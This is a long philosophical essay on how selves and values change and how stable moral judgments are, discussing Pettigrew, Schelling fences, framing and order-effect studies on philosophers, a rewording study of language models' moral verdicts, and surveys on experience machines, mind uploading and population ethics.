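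In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Richard Pettigrew describes spending more than ten years undecided about adopting a child, partly because becoming a parent might change what Pettigrew valued. Pettigrew proposes making such decisions using a weighted average of one's past, present and future values, and compares a person to a collective whose members have different values.

One of the book's examples is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for self-direction, but she expects the training to make her value conformity more. Suppose, with invented figures, that she scores conservation at 7 both now and later, and police work at 3 now but 7.5 once the job has changed her. If only her future self counted, she should join the police. If both selves counted equally, police work would average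 5.25 and she should choose conservation. Police work scores higher only if her future self gets more than eight-ninths of the weight.

The calculation assumes that a 7 means the same thing to Aneri's present and future selves. If each point on the future self's scale were worth two on the present self's, police work would score higher whenever the future self received more than four-fifths of the weight. Pettigrew discusses several ways to put different selves' scores on one scale, but someone still has to choose the method and the weights.

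Giving all the weight to the future self's preferences would be a mistake in any case. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can eliminate by waiting three months. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and almost certainly be glad she didn't wait. That future gladness seems a terrible reason to conceive now.

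Emma could exploit the averaging rule even without meaning to. Suppose she scores her present life at 6 and a life of contented idleness at 2, but could edit herself to score idleness at 10. With equal weights, idleness averages 6 and the options tie. If the idle self would last for a thousand years and weight depended on time, her present objection would have almost no weight. The rule was designed for people whose values change when they take a job or have a child, and it is much less safe for someone who can choose new values to fit the result.

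### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) describes how someone could lose a commitment without ever choosing to give it up. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. But he accepts a million for a pill that makes him only 1 percent less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very peaceful and could save lives by giving the money to charity. The original Gandhi would be happy to stop after five of these pills, but after taking them he cares slightly less about pacifism and doesn't mind losing another 5 percent. He keeps accepting pills until he is rampaging through Delhi.

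If each pill keeps 99 percent of the reluctance that remains, about 95 percent is left after five pills, half after 69, and about 37 percent (0.99^100) after a hundred. Requiring the consent of both the Gandhi before each pill and the Gandhi after it wouldn't stop the decline, because both can approve. A good memory wouldn't stop it either, because the later Gandhi remembers the original clearly and thinks he was too scrupulous.

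The slide depends on every Gandhi tolerating the same further loss. If each tolerated only half as much as the last (5 percent, then 2.5, then 1.25), the slide would stop at about 90 percent. But a man who cares less about killing has no obvious reason to become stricter about it.

Refusing even the first pill would be safe, but Gandhi would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a trivial change. Alexander proposes that he set a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a *Schelling fence*. It is arbitrary, but it works if the person can credibly commit to defending it. Alexander finds the same pattern in staying up to play a computer game. Ten more minutes always seem harmless at midnight, and another ten seem harmless at 12:10, so it helps to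 treat the choice at midnight as one between stopping and playing all night.

A fence can fail in several ways:

- The penalty may be too small. Suppose Gandhi's possessions are worth $3 million to him. At 95 percent he wants five more pills, which pay $5 million, so he breaks his oath and comes out ahead. After that, the friend has nothing left to destroy. A penalty for every extra pill would work better.
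- The later self may control the fence. Emma can't rely on a lock if the edited Emma has the key.
- The limit may protect the wrong thing. Emma could forbid any weakening of her unwillingness to kill people, then edit her idea of a person so that copies don't count. Her unwillingness would remain at 100 percent while she deleted them.

Binding one's future self can be disastrous even when it works, because it protects the earlier values whether or not they are better. Pettigrew mentions Parfit's case of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the peasants the estates he will inherit. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her. Most readers probably side with the young man, but they might not if he were a bigot trying to stop his older self from abandoning his bigotry.

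### How people already change themselves

None of this shows that people should never change their motives. Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that nearly everyone's values change, sometimes abruptly and sometimes because of outside forces. People also change them on purpose. Students take courses partly to learn to care about something, and patients go to therapy to lose a fear. In Pettigrew's book, Giang, a very serious man, wants to value frivolity a little more, so he considers spending more time with a friend who has the balance right. Even Williams agrees that someone terrified of heights has less reason to dread a mountain if he knows he will have lost the fear by the time he reaches it.

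Avoiding change isn't really possible either. As Rushton says, someone who decides in their early twenties never to risk a transformative experience will be a different person by middle age anyway. Reluctance to edit a motive may also come partly from *status quo bias*, a preference for things as they are merely because they are that way.

People have also had a long time to work out precautions. Catholic religious orders require members to spend at least a year as novices and normally several years under temporary vows before making permanent ones. Meanwhile, members can talk to people who stayed and people who left, and they still feel resistance from the rest of their character if the life doesn't suit them. Emma could copy much of this by changing one motive slightly, waiting, and letting people she hasn't edited undo the change without her agreement. But she would have no long record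 of how such edits turn out, and she couldn't tell from her own later approval whether she had gained insight or brainwashed herself.

### Whether outlandish cases count as evidence

Some philosophers think stories about body swaps and character pills can't teach us anything. Kathleen Wilkes argued in 1988 that a thought experiment, like a real one, has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. According to *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017), Wilkes thought stories about personal identity never describe enough of the background. If people could split in two, a university might double in size every few days, and readers have to guess how anybody would cope. Because readers guess differently, they disagree, and no one knows what they are reacting to.

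Wilkes also argued that being able to picture something doesn't make it possible, since anyone can picture an iron bar floating on water. If we imagine a brain operation in the world we know, biology rules it out, and if we imagine it in another world, we have no idea what we would say there. Wilkes wanted philosophers to study real scientific cases instead.

Beck, in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, thinks dismissing these cases is a serious mistake. In Beck's view, an outlandish case can refute a theory of identity even though it can't support a rival one. Jakob Elster asked in 2011 how outlandish a case in ethics could be. He considered the complaints that moral principles only have to work in this world and that our intuitions about very different worlds are unreliable, and concluded that these are reasons for caution but not for excluding such cases altogether.

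If emulation turns out to be possible, the first complaint fails, because people in Emma's world would copy and edit minds. The biological objections to transplants wouldn't apply to minds stored as files either. The second complaint would still apply, and it would be more serious, since Emma could act on an unreliable intuition. Wilkes's point about missing background also remains, at least for today's readers. Emma would know how her society handled copies and they don't, so their reactions to a one-paragraph story are weak evidence of what she would decide.

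Parfit, though, uses imaginary cases to find out what people believe rather than what is true, and a confused reaction is informative for that purpose. Williams's case also survives Wilkes's criticism better than most. Two readers might disagree because they guessed differently about the background, but such guesses don't so easily explain why one reader who knew that both stories described the same operation believed both answers.

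## Experiments on the stability of moral judgments

Williams was one philosopher reporting on two stories he had written, whereas psychologists have tested for framing and order effects in samples of hundreds of people, and have asked the same people the same question again a week later. Machery's argument against thought experiments relies on studies of this kind. Most of them use runaway trolleys, epidemics and scarce medical treatment rather than unprecedented choices, but they measure how much people's moral judgments change.

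### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

The order in which cases are presented affects even professional philosophers' moral judgments, although they are trained in argument and many have taught the trolley problem for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases to philosophers, other academics and non-academics, and varied which case came first. In one pair, adapted from the trolley cases that Greene used, someone either pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar or flips a switch to divert it onto one person. When the push came first, 73 percent of the philosophers rated both acts the same, compared with 54 percent when the switch came first. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly to match, but people who have just accepted the switch often still condemn the push.

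The order of the cases also seemed to influence which principles philosophers endorsed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them about the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch case first, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen the push case first. Some had apparently chosen a principle to fit a judgment that depended on the order.

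Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effects. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. They asked half the participants to reflect carefully, think of arguments on both sides and consider other ways of describing each case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after reading a case before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the other participants.

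Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the same act went from slightly good to slightly bad. The effect size *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.62. The average rating for the push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The shifts were no smaller among philosophers or among people who had to wait, although the samples were large enough that even a small difference would probably have shown up.

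The same participants also chose between two programs for responding to an epidemic that would otherwise kill 800 people, or to a similar nuclear accident. In the epidemic, one program saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the results described as lives saved, and others read the same results described as deaths. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this kind of problem famous in 1981. On the first such problem each participant saw, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble with the lives-saved wording, and 79 percent chose it with the deaths wording. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

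About 20 percent of the philosophers claimed expertise on the trolley problem and double effect, and 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment. Neither group's judgments were any more stable. Among specialists in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases equally was 26 percent when the switch case came first and 56 percent when it came second. Among philosophers who did not specialize in ethics, the share rose only from 42 to 52 percent. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, since the comparison included only 99 of them.

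The finding about principles didn't hold up as well. In 2015 the order of the cases had no clear effect on whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59 versus 62 percent). The effect on the switch case is better supported. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* cites several other studies in which people judged the switch case more harshly after reading the push case.

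### Whether changing an answer is a mistake

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that people may learn something from the case they read first. Someone who has just thought about pushing a hiker may notice more clearly that flipping the switch also kills a person. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that experts were unlikely to learn much about such familiar cases within a few minutes. They also pointed out that everyone had read both cases before answering the 2012 question about double effect. This second reply is weaker now that the order effect on that question has failed to replicate. But even if learning explains the shift, people who saw the switch case first judged it without something they needed to know. Their answers are no better for that, though the people themselves may be excused.

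Horne and Livengood also noted that order affects what people see and hear, and nobody concludes from this that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman agreed that a small or rare effect would be harmless, but they were worried because they had found effects in every type of case they tried, typically shifting opinion by 10 to 20 percentage points. People can also check a doubtful visual impression by walking closer, but they have no similar way to check their judgment about the switch case.

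The philosopher Regina Rini found it odd that the order had any effect on experts. Peter Singer has argued for decades that refusing to help the distant poor is like letting a child drown, and if someone asked him about it at a conference, he would just remember his answer. Rini suggested that the philosophers whose answers changed with the order had never settled on a view about trolleys, which would do no harm as long as they didn't build theories on their reactions. The 2015 questions about stable opinions were partly a response to this. Rini replied that few professionals like to call their opinions unstable, and that it would be better to test philosophers who use a particular intuition in their own work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that the best-known writers on the trolley problem would change their answers in this way. Still, a person's own assurance that their moral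 views are settled is weak evidence that they are, which matters to anyone choosing whom to emulate.

David Mandel suggested instead that readers of the epidemic problem may take "200 people saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "600 dead" to mean at least 600. The safe program would then be better under the first wording than under the second, so changing one's answer would be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that people should then have read the second problem the same way, but answers to it were closer to an even split. They also expected experts on framing to know that the numbers were exact.

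The epidemic is also a poor test because both programs save 200 people on average, since a quarter of 800 is 200. Anyone who cares only about the expected number of survivors faces a tie, but the questionnaire made them pick one program. If the wording only broke that tie, they didn't make a mistake. This doesn't explain the trolley results, because participants there could choose "neither good nor bad" and their ratings still changed.

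*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, published by Horvath and Wiegmann in 2021, is slightly more favorable to philosophers than earlier studies. It reports an experiment, with an analysis announced in advance, that tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man on a pier can make noises that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more likely to say he should do it when the question mentioned the swimmers' rescue than when it mentioned the fisherman's death. The philosophers showed no significant effect in this case, but they did in a version of the epidemic problem. Overall, wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but that difference could have been due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that the result in the shark case wouldn't survive a correction for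 testing several effects at once. They think philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but that only experiments can show which ones.

### The same question a week later

When a study rewords a dilemma, people can dispute whether the change was relevant. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) changed only the characters' names. In the study, 288 people, nearly all of them British, judged six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save others, usually five. Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again in the same order. On average, 14 percent of participants switched between "should do it" and "should not" on a given dilemma. The figure was 8 percent for a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs and 20 percent for a visitor who could redirect poison gas towards one worker. The average reversal covered about three and a half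 points on a seven-point scale, so most were not small movements around the middle.

To check whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested 241 of them again a week later. Most of the changes didn't last. People who had reversed an answer between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse it again than people who hadn't. About 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, but these participants made only about 19 percent of the reversals.

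Between the first two rounds, 46 percent of participants never reversed an answer. Chance could produce nearly the same figure, even without a large group of people whose judgment is steady. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse, at the rates observed for the six dilemmas, about 41 percent would have reversed none of their answers. With twenty such dilemmas, only about 5 percent would have.

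Some of the reversals must be measurement error, such as careless reading or a slip of the mouse. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded people who failed an attention check, but they accept that moral judgment in real life could be more stable than they measured. Judgments about the dilemmas don't seem to be unusually unstable. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires about general moral views.

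In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients reappeared across sessions, with their positions and details rearranged. Stability was the share of a person's answers for each pair that favored the patient they chose more often. It was about 99 percent for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86 and 90 percent for pairs that divided opinion. Only 19 people in one study and 52 in the other answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

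A score of 86 percent indicates less consistency than it seems to, because the lowest possible score is 50 percent. Whichever patient is chosen more often counts as the favorite, so tossing a coin twenty times would give a score of about 59 percent on average. Judging from the averages and spread in the larger study, two answers from the same person to the same controversial pair would differ about a fifth of the time. Only 5 of that study's 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

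Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's other answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to factors such as waiting time and dependents. People's answers were least stable when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. Some of this instability may therefore be harmless, like Emma saving Ana on one occasion and Ben on another. But if a hospital surveyed its staff only once to decide who gets a kidney, the results would depend partly on the staff's values and partly on the day they were asked.

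### Average shifts and individual changes

Some of the best-known experiments have unusually large effects. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options by either their good results or their bad ones. In experiments that gave each wording to different people, the average effect size (d) was 0.50. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals being more likely to publish striking results. If opinion is evenly divided overall and follows a bell curve, a d of 0.50 means that about 60 percent approve under one wording and 40 percent under the other, while a d of 0.22 means about 54 and 46 percent. The philosophers' 47-point swing on the epidemic is far larger than either of these differences.

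Changing the language of a dilemma has a similarly modest effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from 9,672 people. Reading a dilemma in a foreign language made people slightly more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, mainly when the dilemma involved direct personal harm. The effect was about 0.23 on a scale close to Cohen's d.

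The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton used averages like these in 2016 to argue that moral intuitions are fairly reliable. In the studies she reviewed, the share of people giving a particular answer differed by about 20 percentage points between wordings, and she concluded that about 80 percent of judgments would survive the rewording. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't reveal how many individuals would change their answer. Suppose 60 of every 100 people approve of an act when they read about lives saved, and 40 approve when they read about lives lost. Here are three populations that would all produce those figures:

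| | Few people change | More people change | Everyone changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve under both wordings | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Approve only when reading about lives saved | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Approve only when reading about lives lost | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Disapprove under both wordings | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total who change their answer** | **20** | **60** | **100** |

People who change in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. If *a* percent of people approve only under the first wording and *b* percent only under the second, the groups differ by *a* − *b* points, but *a* + *b* percent of people would change their answers. So a gap of 20 points means that at least 20 percent would change their answers, and Demaree-Cotton's 80 percent is the largest share that could stay the same.

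Her conclusion may still be roughly right. The right-hand column is hard to believe, because it requires 40 percent of people to like an act *more* when the description dwells on the deaths. The truth is probably closer to the left-hand column, plus some people who would have changed their answer even without the rewording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 14 percent of their participants reversed without any meaningful rewording, which suggests that this group is not negligible. That is more than the roughly 9-point gap that remains after correcting for publication bias. Even so, most answers to any one question seem to stay the same after a single rewording.

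To count how many people change their judgment, researchers have to show both wordings to the same person, but only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis used this design. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used it to test four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A weakness of the design is that people who notice the repetition may match their second answer to their first.

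It is also unclear how much reliability is enough. Joshua May, much like Demaree-Cotton, has argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only in small ways. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) disputes the estimates and argues that framing effects would be a problem even if May were right about their size. How much reliability is enough depends on how people use the judgments. For a single opinion about a story, an 80 percent chance of surviving a rewording is tolerable. But if a plan for a galaxy depended on ten judgments, each with an independent 80 percent chance, the chance that all ten survived would be only about 11 percent.

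### Steady intuitions that contradict each other

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that people's moral judgments are much more stable than psychologists used to think. Many of them once grouped framing with *priming*, in which a trivial feature of the surroundings, such as a dirty desk or a hot cup of coffee, supposedly altered people's judgments. Attempts to repeat the priming experiments failed badly, and Knobe concludes that small changes in someone's situation don't radically alter their moral judgments.

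Framing effects have replicated, but Knobe thinks they are a different phenomenon. In the epidemic problem, Knobe feels that the safe program is right under one description, that the gamble is right under the other, and that the right answer can't depend on the description. These intuitions can't all be true, but each is stable and Knobe has all three at once. They persist, as an optical illusion does after someone has measured the lines.

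Knobe has also reviewed research on differences between demographic groups, and argued that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across them. When experimenters find an unexpected pattern of judgments in one group, they tend to find it in others too. Stephen Stich and Machery reject this reading and point to many studies that did find differences. If Knobe is right, it would matter less which person became the emulation, at least for the kinds of judgment people share. Agreement wouldn't make those judgments correct, since a bias can be universal.

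Knobe's account fits Williams well, since he held both of his convictions at once. It doesn't explain why people reverse their answers from one week to the next when the wording stays the same, unless most of those reversals are measurement error. It is only partly reassuring about Emma. If the contradiction between her intuitions is stable, she can notice it and think about it, but until she does, an adviser who knows which wording produces which answer can get whichever answer they want.

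### Rewording tests on language models

One argument for emulation is that a human mind might judge strange situations better than an AI would, so it matters how AI systems do on similar tests. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had an AI model rewrite the stories while preserving the central conflict, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as an added remark about the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged the original story again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24 percent. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 23 percent even when the story stayed the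 same. Models that reason at length before answering were also sensitive to how the researchers asked. Newer models may do better or worse. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show that people are steadier than the models. The 24 percent isn't comparable to the 14 percent of people who reversed their answers to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas, because those people read the same text twice and could reverse only by crossing the middle of a scale, whereas the models read a rewritten story and chose among five verdicts. A fair comparison would give people and models the same stories with the same changes.

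### From trolleys to new choices

As with the two words for stopping Dai's game, the shift in the philosophers' answers about the epidemic sets a minimum for their error rate. At least 23 percent of their answers were wrong if each philosopher had a right answer, even one that differed from person to person, and at least 44 percent were wrong if the same answer was right for everyone. Neither figure applies to anyone for whom the two programs were equally good.

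Stable answers don't set a maximum in the same way. In one pair that Boerstler and colleagues designed to be easy, nearly everyone chose a patient of normal weight who had waited seven years over a morbidly obese patient who had waited one. The longer wait is a respectable reason for that choice, and the difference in weight may not be, but the stability score would be the same whichever reason people used.

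Trolley-type dilemmas resemble an emulation's choices in some ways. Hardly anyone has faced one, no one finds out afterwards whether they answered correctly, and the stories separate features that usually go together, such as killing someone and touching them. But the people at risk are ordinary humans who already exist, and the person choosing is told exactly what each option will do to them. Neither option creates anybody or changes the chooser's values. Philosophers know these cases very well, so surprise can't explain why philosophers' answers are unstable.

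It is hard to say whether an emulation's judgments would be more or less stable than the ones in these experiments. Philosophers write dilemmas that set strong considerations against each other, and people's judgments are least stable when the options seem nearly equal to them. A new choice could be much easier. For example, almost everyone would readily decide against filling a galaxy with bricks, even though no one has faced that choice before. But people who give inconsistent answers about a puzzle they have taught for years may be even less consistent about one they have never seen.

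The limited evidence suggests that strangeness alone doesn't make answers unstable. The dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs is one of the more bizarre of the six, but people reversed their answers to it least often. Dilemmas in general were also about as stable as ordinary moral opinions. This doesn't refute Greene, who claims that instincts about unfamiliar problems are unlikely to be *correct*. None of these researchers set out to vary how new a case was. A direct test would give the same people a familiar dilemma and a completely new one that divide opinion to the same degree, then ask both again a week later.

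## Experiments on enhancement, uploading and the far future

Researchers have also asked people about pleasure machines, uploaded minds, the best size for a civilization and the end of humanity. These subjects are much closer to Emma's choices than trolleys are, but the answers are harder to interpret. Schwitzgebel and Cushman swapped the order of two cases without changing the cases themselves. In most of these experiments, the researchers changed the story, so a shift in the answers can have three explanations. People may have shown a bias by reacting to something that shouldn't matter. They may have disbelieved part of the story and so answered a different question. Or the stories may differ in a way that does matter, in which case people were right to answer differently.

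### Refusing a lifetime of pleasure

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could make people feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He asked whether anyone should plug in for life. In a 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everybody, so nobody has to stay out to help others, and users forget that they have plugged in.

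Nozick thought people's reluctance to plug in meant that they value reality itself, not only how life feels. Many philosophers came to regard this as a decisive objection to *hedonism* about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. But the objection works only if Nozick's explanation of the reluctance is the best one.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked students whether they would plug into the machine, and 84 percent of those who read the 1974 story refused. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 percent of the refusers rejected some part of the story, for instance worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10 percent added details that weren't in it. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick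 had told readers to ignore such responsibilities because those people could plug in too.

Disbelief was common, but it can't account for the whole result. Out of 100 students, 84 would refuse. Excluding 44 percent of those refusals leaves 47, against 16 students who accepted, so three-quarters of the remaining students still refuse. Even if all the excluded students would have plugged in had they believed the scenario, 47 of the 100 would still have refused.

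Philosophers were no better than laypeople at following the thought experiment's rules. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found the same kinds of misreading in 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the laypeople. One philosopher replied that they could not ignore "my husband and son".

### Waking up in the machine

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, tells you that your entire life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. If people care a great deal about reality, most should say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 percent chose reality. In 2010, De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, people's reluctance to leave the life they know, whether it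 is real or virtual. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds dislike of risk as another possible cause.

The 13 percent figure is weak evidence because each version of the story had only 24 respondents, so it represents about three people. The versions also differed in what real life was like. In one, the real person was in a maximum-security prison, while in others real life was about as pleasant as the virtual one, or more so. People could prefer a pleasant illusion to prison without being biased. Even when real life is pleasant, unplugging means losing every friend one has ever had, which is a good reason to stay.

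Status quo bias exists. In a classic experiment, researchers rewarded some students with a mug and others with a bar of chocolate, then offered to let them trade. About 90 percent kept what they had. Because the researchers had decided who got which, it is unlikely that nearly everyone had received the one they preferred. But people have better reasons to be attached to their lives than to a mug they have just received.

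Weijers tried to separate the possible causes by changing the story in stages:

| Version | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 story | 84% |
| A rewritten story with fewer distractions | about 68% |
| The same, but choosing for a stranger | about 56% |
| The same, but the stranger has already spent half their life in the machine | about 45% |

The largest drop comes from removing distractions, which suggests that disbelief and misreading had more effect than any single bias. Choosing for a stranger may make people more detached and so less biased. But it may also pose a different moral question, since someone can give up pleasure for their own ideals without wanting to impose them on others. Löhr notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Only the last change, which accounts for about 12 of the 40 points, deals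 directly with the status quo. Even that change is confounded, because Weijers's stranger has had most of their enjoyable experiences inside the machine, which is some evidence that it suits them.

Other philosophers remove differences in pleasure by describing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine, and asking which is better. When Rowland tested a version of this in 2017, more than 90 percent of participants said a stranger should choose the real life. But participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. The real life also helps other people, so some may have judged which life was morally better rather than which was better for the stranger. Someone who was merely unsure whether reality matters would also choose the real life, since the stranger would lose nothing by it.

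Together, the results suggest that most people give contact with reality some weight, but that enough pleasure could outweigh it. They support neither Nozick's confident conclusion nor the opposite one, that people only care about keeping what they have.

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill in 2018, and the share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 percent. Part of the increase could be bias, because a pill is more familiar than a tank. But the pill changes only how people feel, and they can still see the world as it is and act in it, which surely matters. Emma's edits would be more like the pill, because she could make herself cheerful without losing touch with anyone, but the danger is that she might feel cheerful about things that ought to worry her.

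### Testing a reluctance to change

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias about enhancement. When someone objects to increasing some quantity, such as human intelligence, the test is whether they would also object to reducing it. If they oppose both changes, they must think the present amount is about the best one. Only a few of the possible amounts can be best, so they owe an explanation of why the actual amount is one of them. A page called *Reversal test* applies this to lifespan. Anyone who thinks longer lives would be bad should either want shorter ones or have a strong reason to believe the current length is ideal.

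Emma feels uneasy about doubling the number of things she can hold in mind at once, but she certainly wouldn't halve it. Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, she then has to explain why her current capacity is better than either more or less. A biological human could say that evolution struck a balance, because a bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous. Emma has no biological body, so this reason doesn't apply to her. She may have other reasons, such as a worry that the change would unsettle the rest of her mind or make old friends seem unbearably slow. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge, though they also conclude that the case for cognitive enhancement is very strong if only consequences count. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked one way of meeting the challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

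The reversal test treats opposition to both raising and lowering a quantity as a sign of status quo bias, unless there is a good reason to think the current level is best. The test seems to work badly for motives. Suppose Emma opposes halving her concern for strangers because strangers would suffer, and opposes doubling it because she would neglect her friends. If she cared twice as much, she would judge by those stronger motives, so she would probably find that level about right and again oppose both changes. Her opposition therefore isn't good evidence of status quo bias, and it isn't evidence that she has the right amount of concern either.

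### Disgust, science fiction and uploading

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, looked for traits that go with moral approval of moving a person's consciousness to another medium. People with strong sexual disgust or a strong concern for moral purity tended to condemn it. Science fiction fans approved more, and older people approved less. Religious people approved less in an American sample but not in a Finnish one. According to passages quoted in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, Laakasuo and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including personality, values and a general tendency to think rationally. A later survey of 1,007 people, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues' *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, linked approval to beliefs about the afterlife and the meaning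 of life. Earlier work had linked approval to fear of death.

The connection with sexual disgust looks like a bias, since copying a brain into a computer involves no sex. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo says that his group keeps finding the connection but "cannot make heads or tails" of why it exists.

Any of the three explanations could account for the effect of science fiction. People who have never heard of uploading may recoil merely because it is strange, or fans may have lost a healthy caution. Disbelief could produce the same pattern. Someone who assumes that the upload would be only a recording will think that the procedure kills a person, while a fan accepts the story's claim that the person survives. The two might still agree completely about the ethics of killing. If survival depends on the body, as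 Williams was tempted to think, the condemnation rests on a morally relevant difference. The link is also only a correlation, and perhaps people read science fiction because they already like the idea of leaving their bodies.

These results bear on who gets copied. People who score high on *Machiavellianism*, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, are more likely to approve of uploading. Approving doesn't mean volunteering, but if the volunteers resemble the people who approve, the first emulations may be less squeamish and more manipulative than the average person, an undesirable combination in a mind with great power.

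### How many happy people a world needs

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on how people judge the creation of populations. It reports nine experiments with 5,776 people. One experiment described a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love, while the others always feel as if someone is torturing them. Participants judged how many must be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't. Their average answer was 76 percent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

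People may give suffering extra weight, or they may think that torture is more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues told another group that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to 62 percent. Most of that drop came from making the feelings mild, since an earlier experiment that used mild feelings but didn't say they were equal had produced an average of 65 percent. But the share of people who answered 50 or 51 percent rose from 20 to 37 percent. So part of the apparent preference for avoiding suffering comes from how intense people imagine suffering to be, and part seems to be a real difference in what they value.

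Participants' answers changed surprisingly little with the intensity of happiness and unhappiness. In one version, the happy people were extremely happy and the unhappy people only mildly unhappy, yet participants still wanted 62 percent of the population to be happy. They had just read a scale on which the best possible bliss was +100 and a very mild unhappiness was −1. If happiness and unhappiness can be added up, one person at +100 balances a hundred at −1, so about 1 percent would be enough. Even if "mildly unhappy" meant −10, 9 percent would do. A person could consistently hold that a world should exist only if most of its people are happy, regardless of intensity, but it seems at least as likely that many participants started from 50 percent and moved up a bit.

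Caviola and colleagues also asked whether adding one person would improve a world, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as neutral. Adding an extremely happy person to an empty world scored 5.6, and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 2.4. Both scores are 1.6 points from neutral, so participants gave suffering no extra weight here. They also disagreed with Narveson's view that creating a happy person is no improvement. In 2019, the economist Dean Spears similarly found that nearly three-quarters of participants thought a future child's happiness and suffering were both relevant to a couple's decision to have the child.

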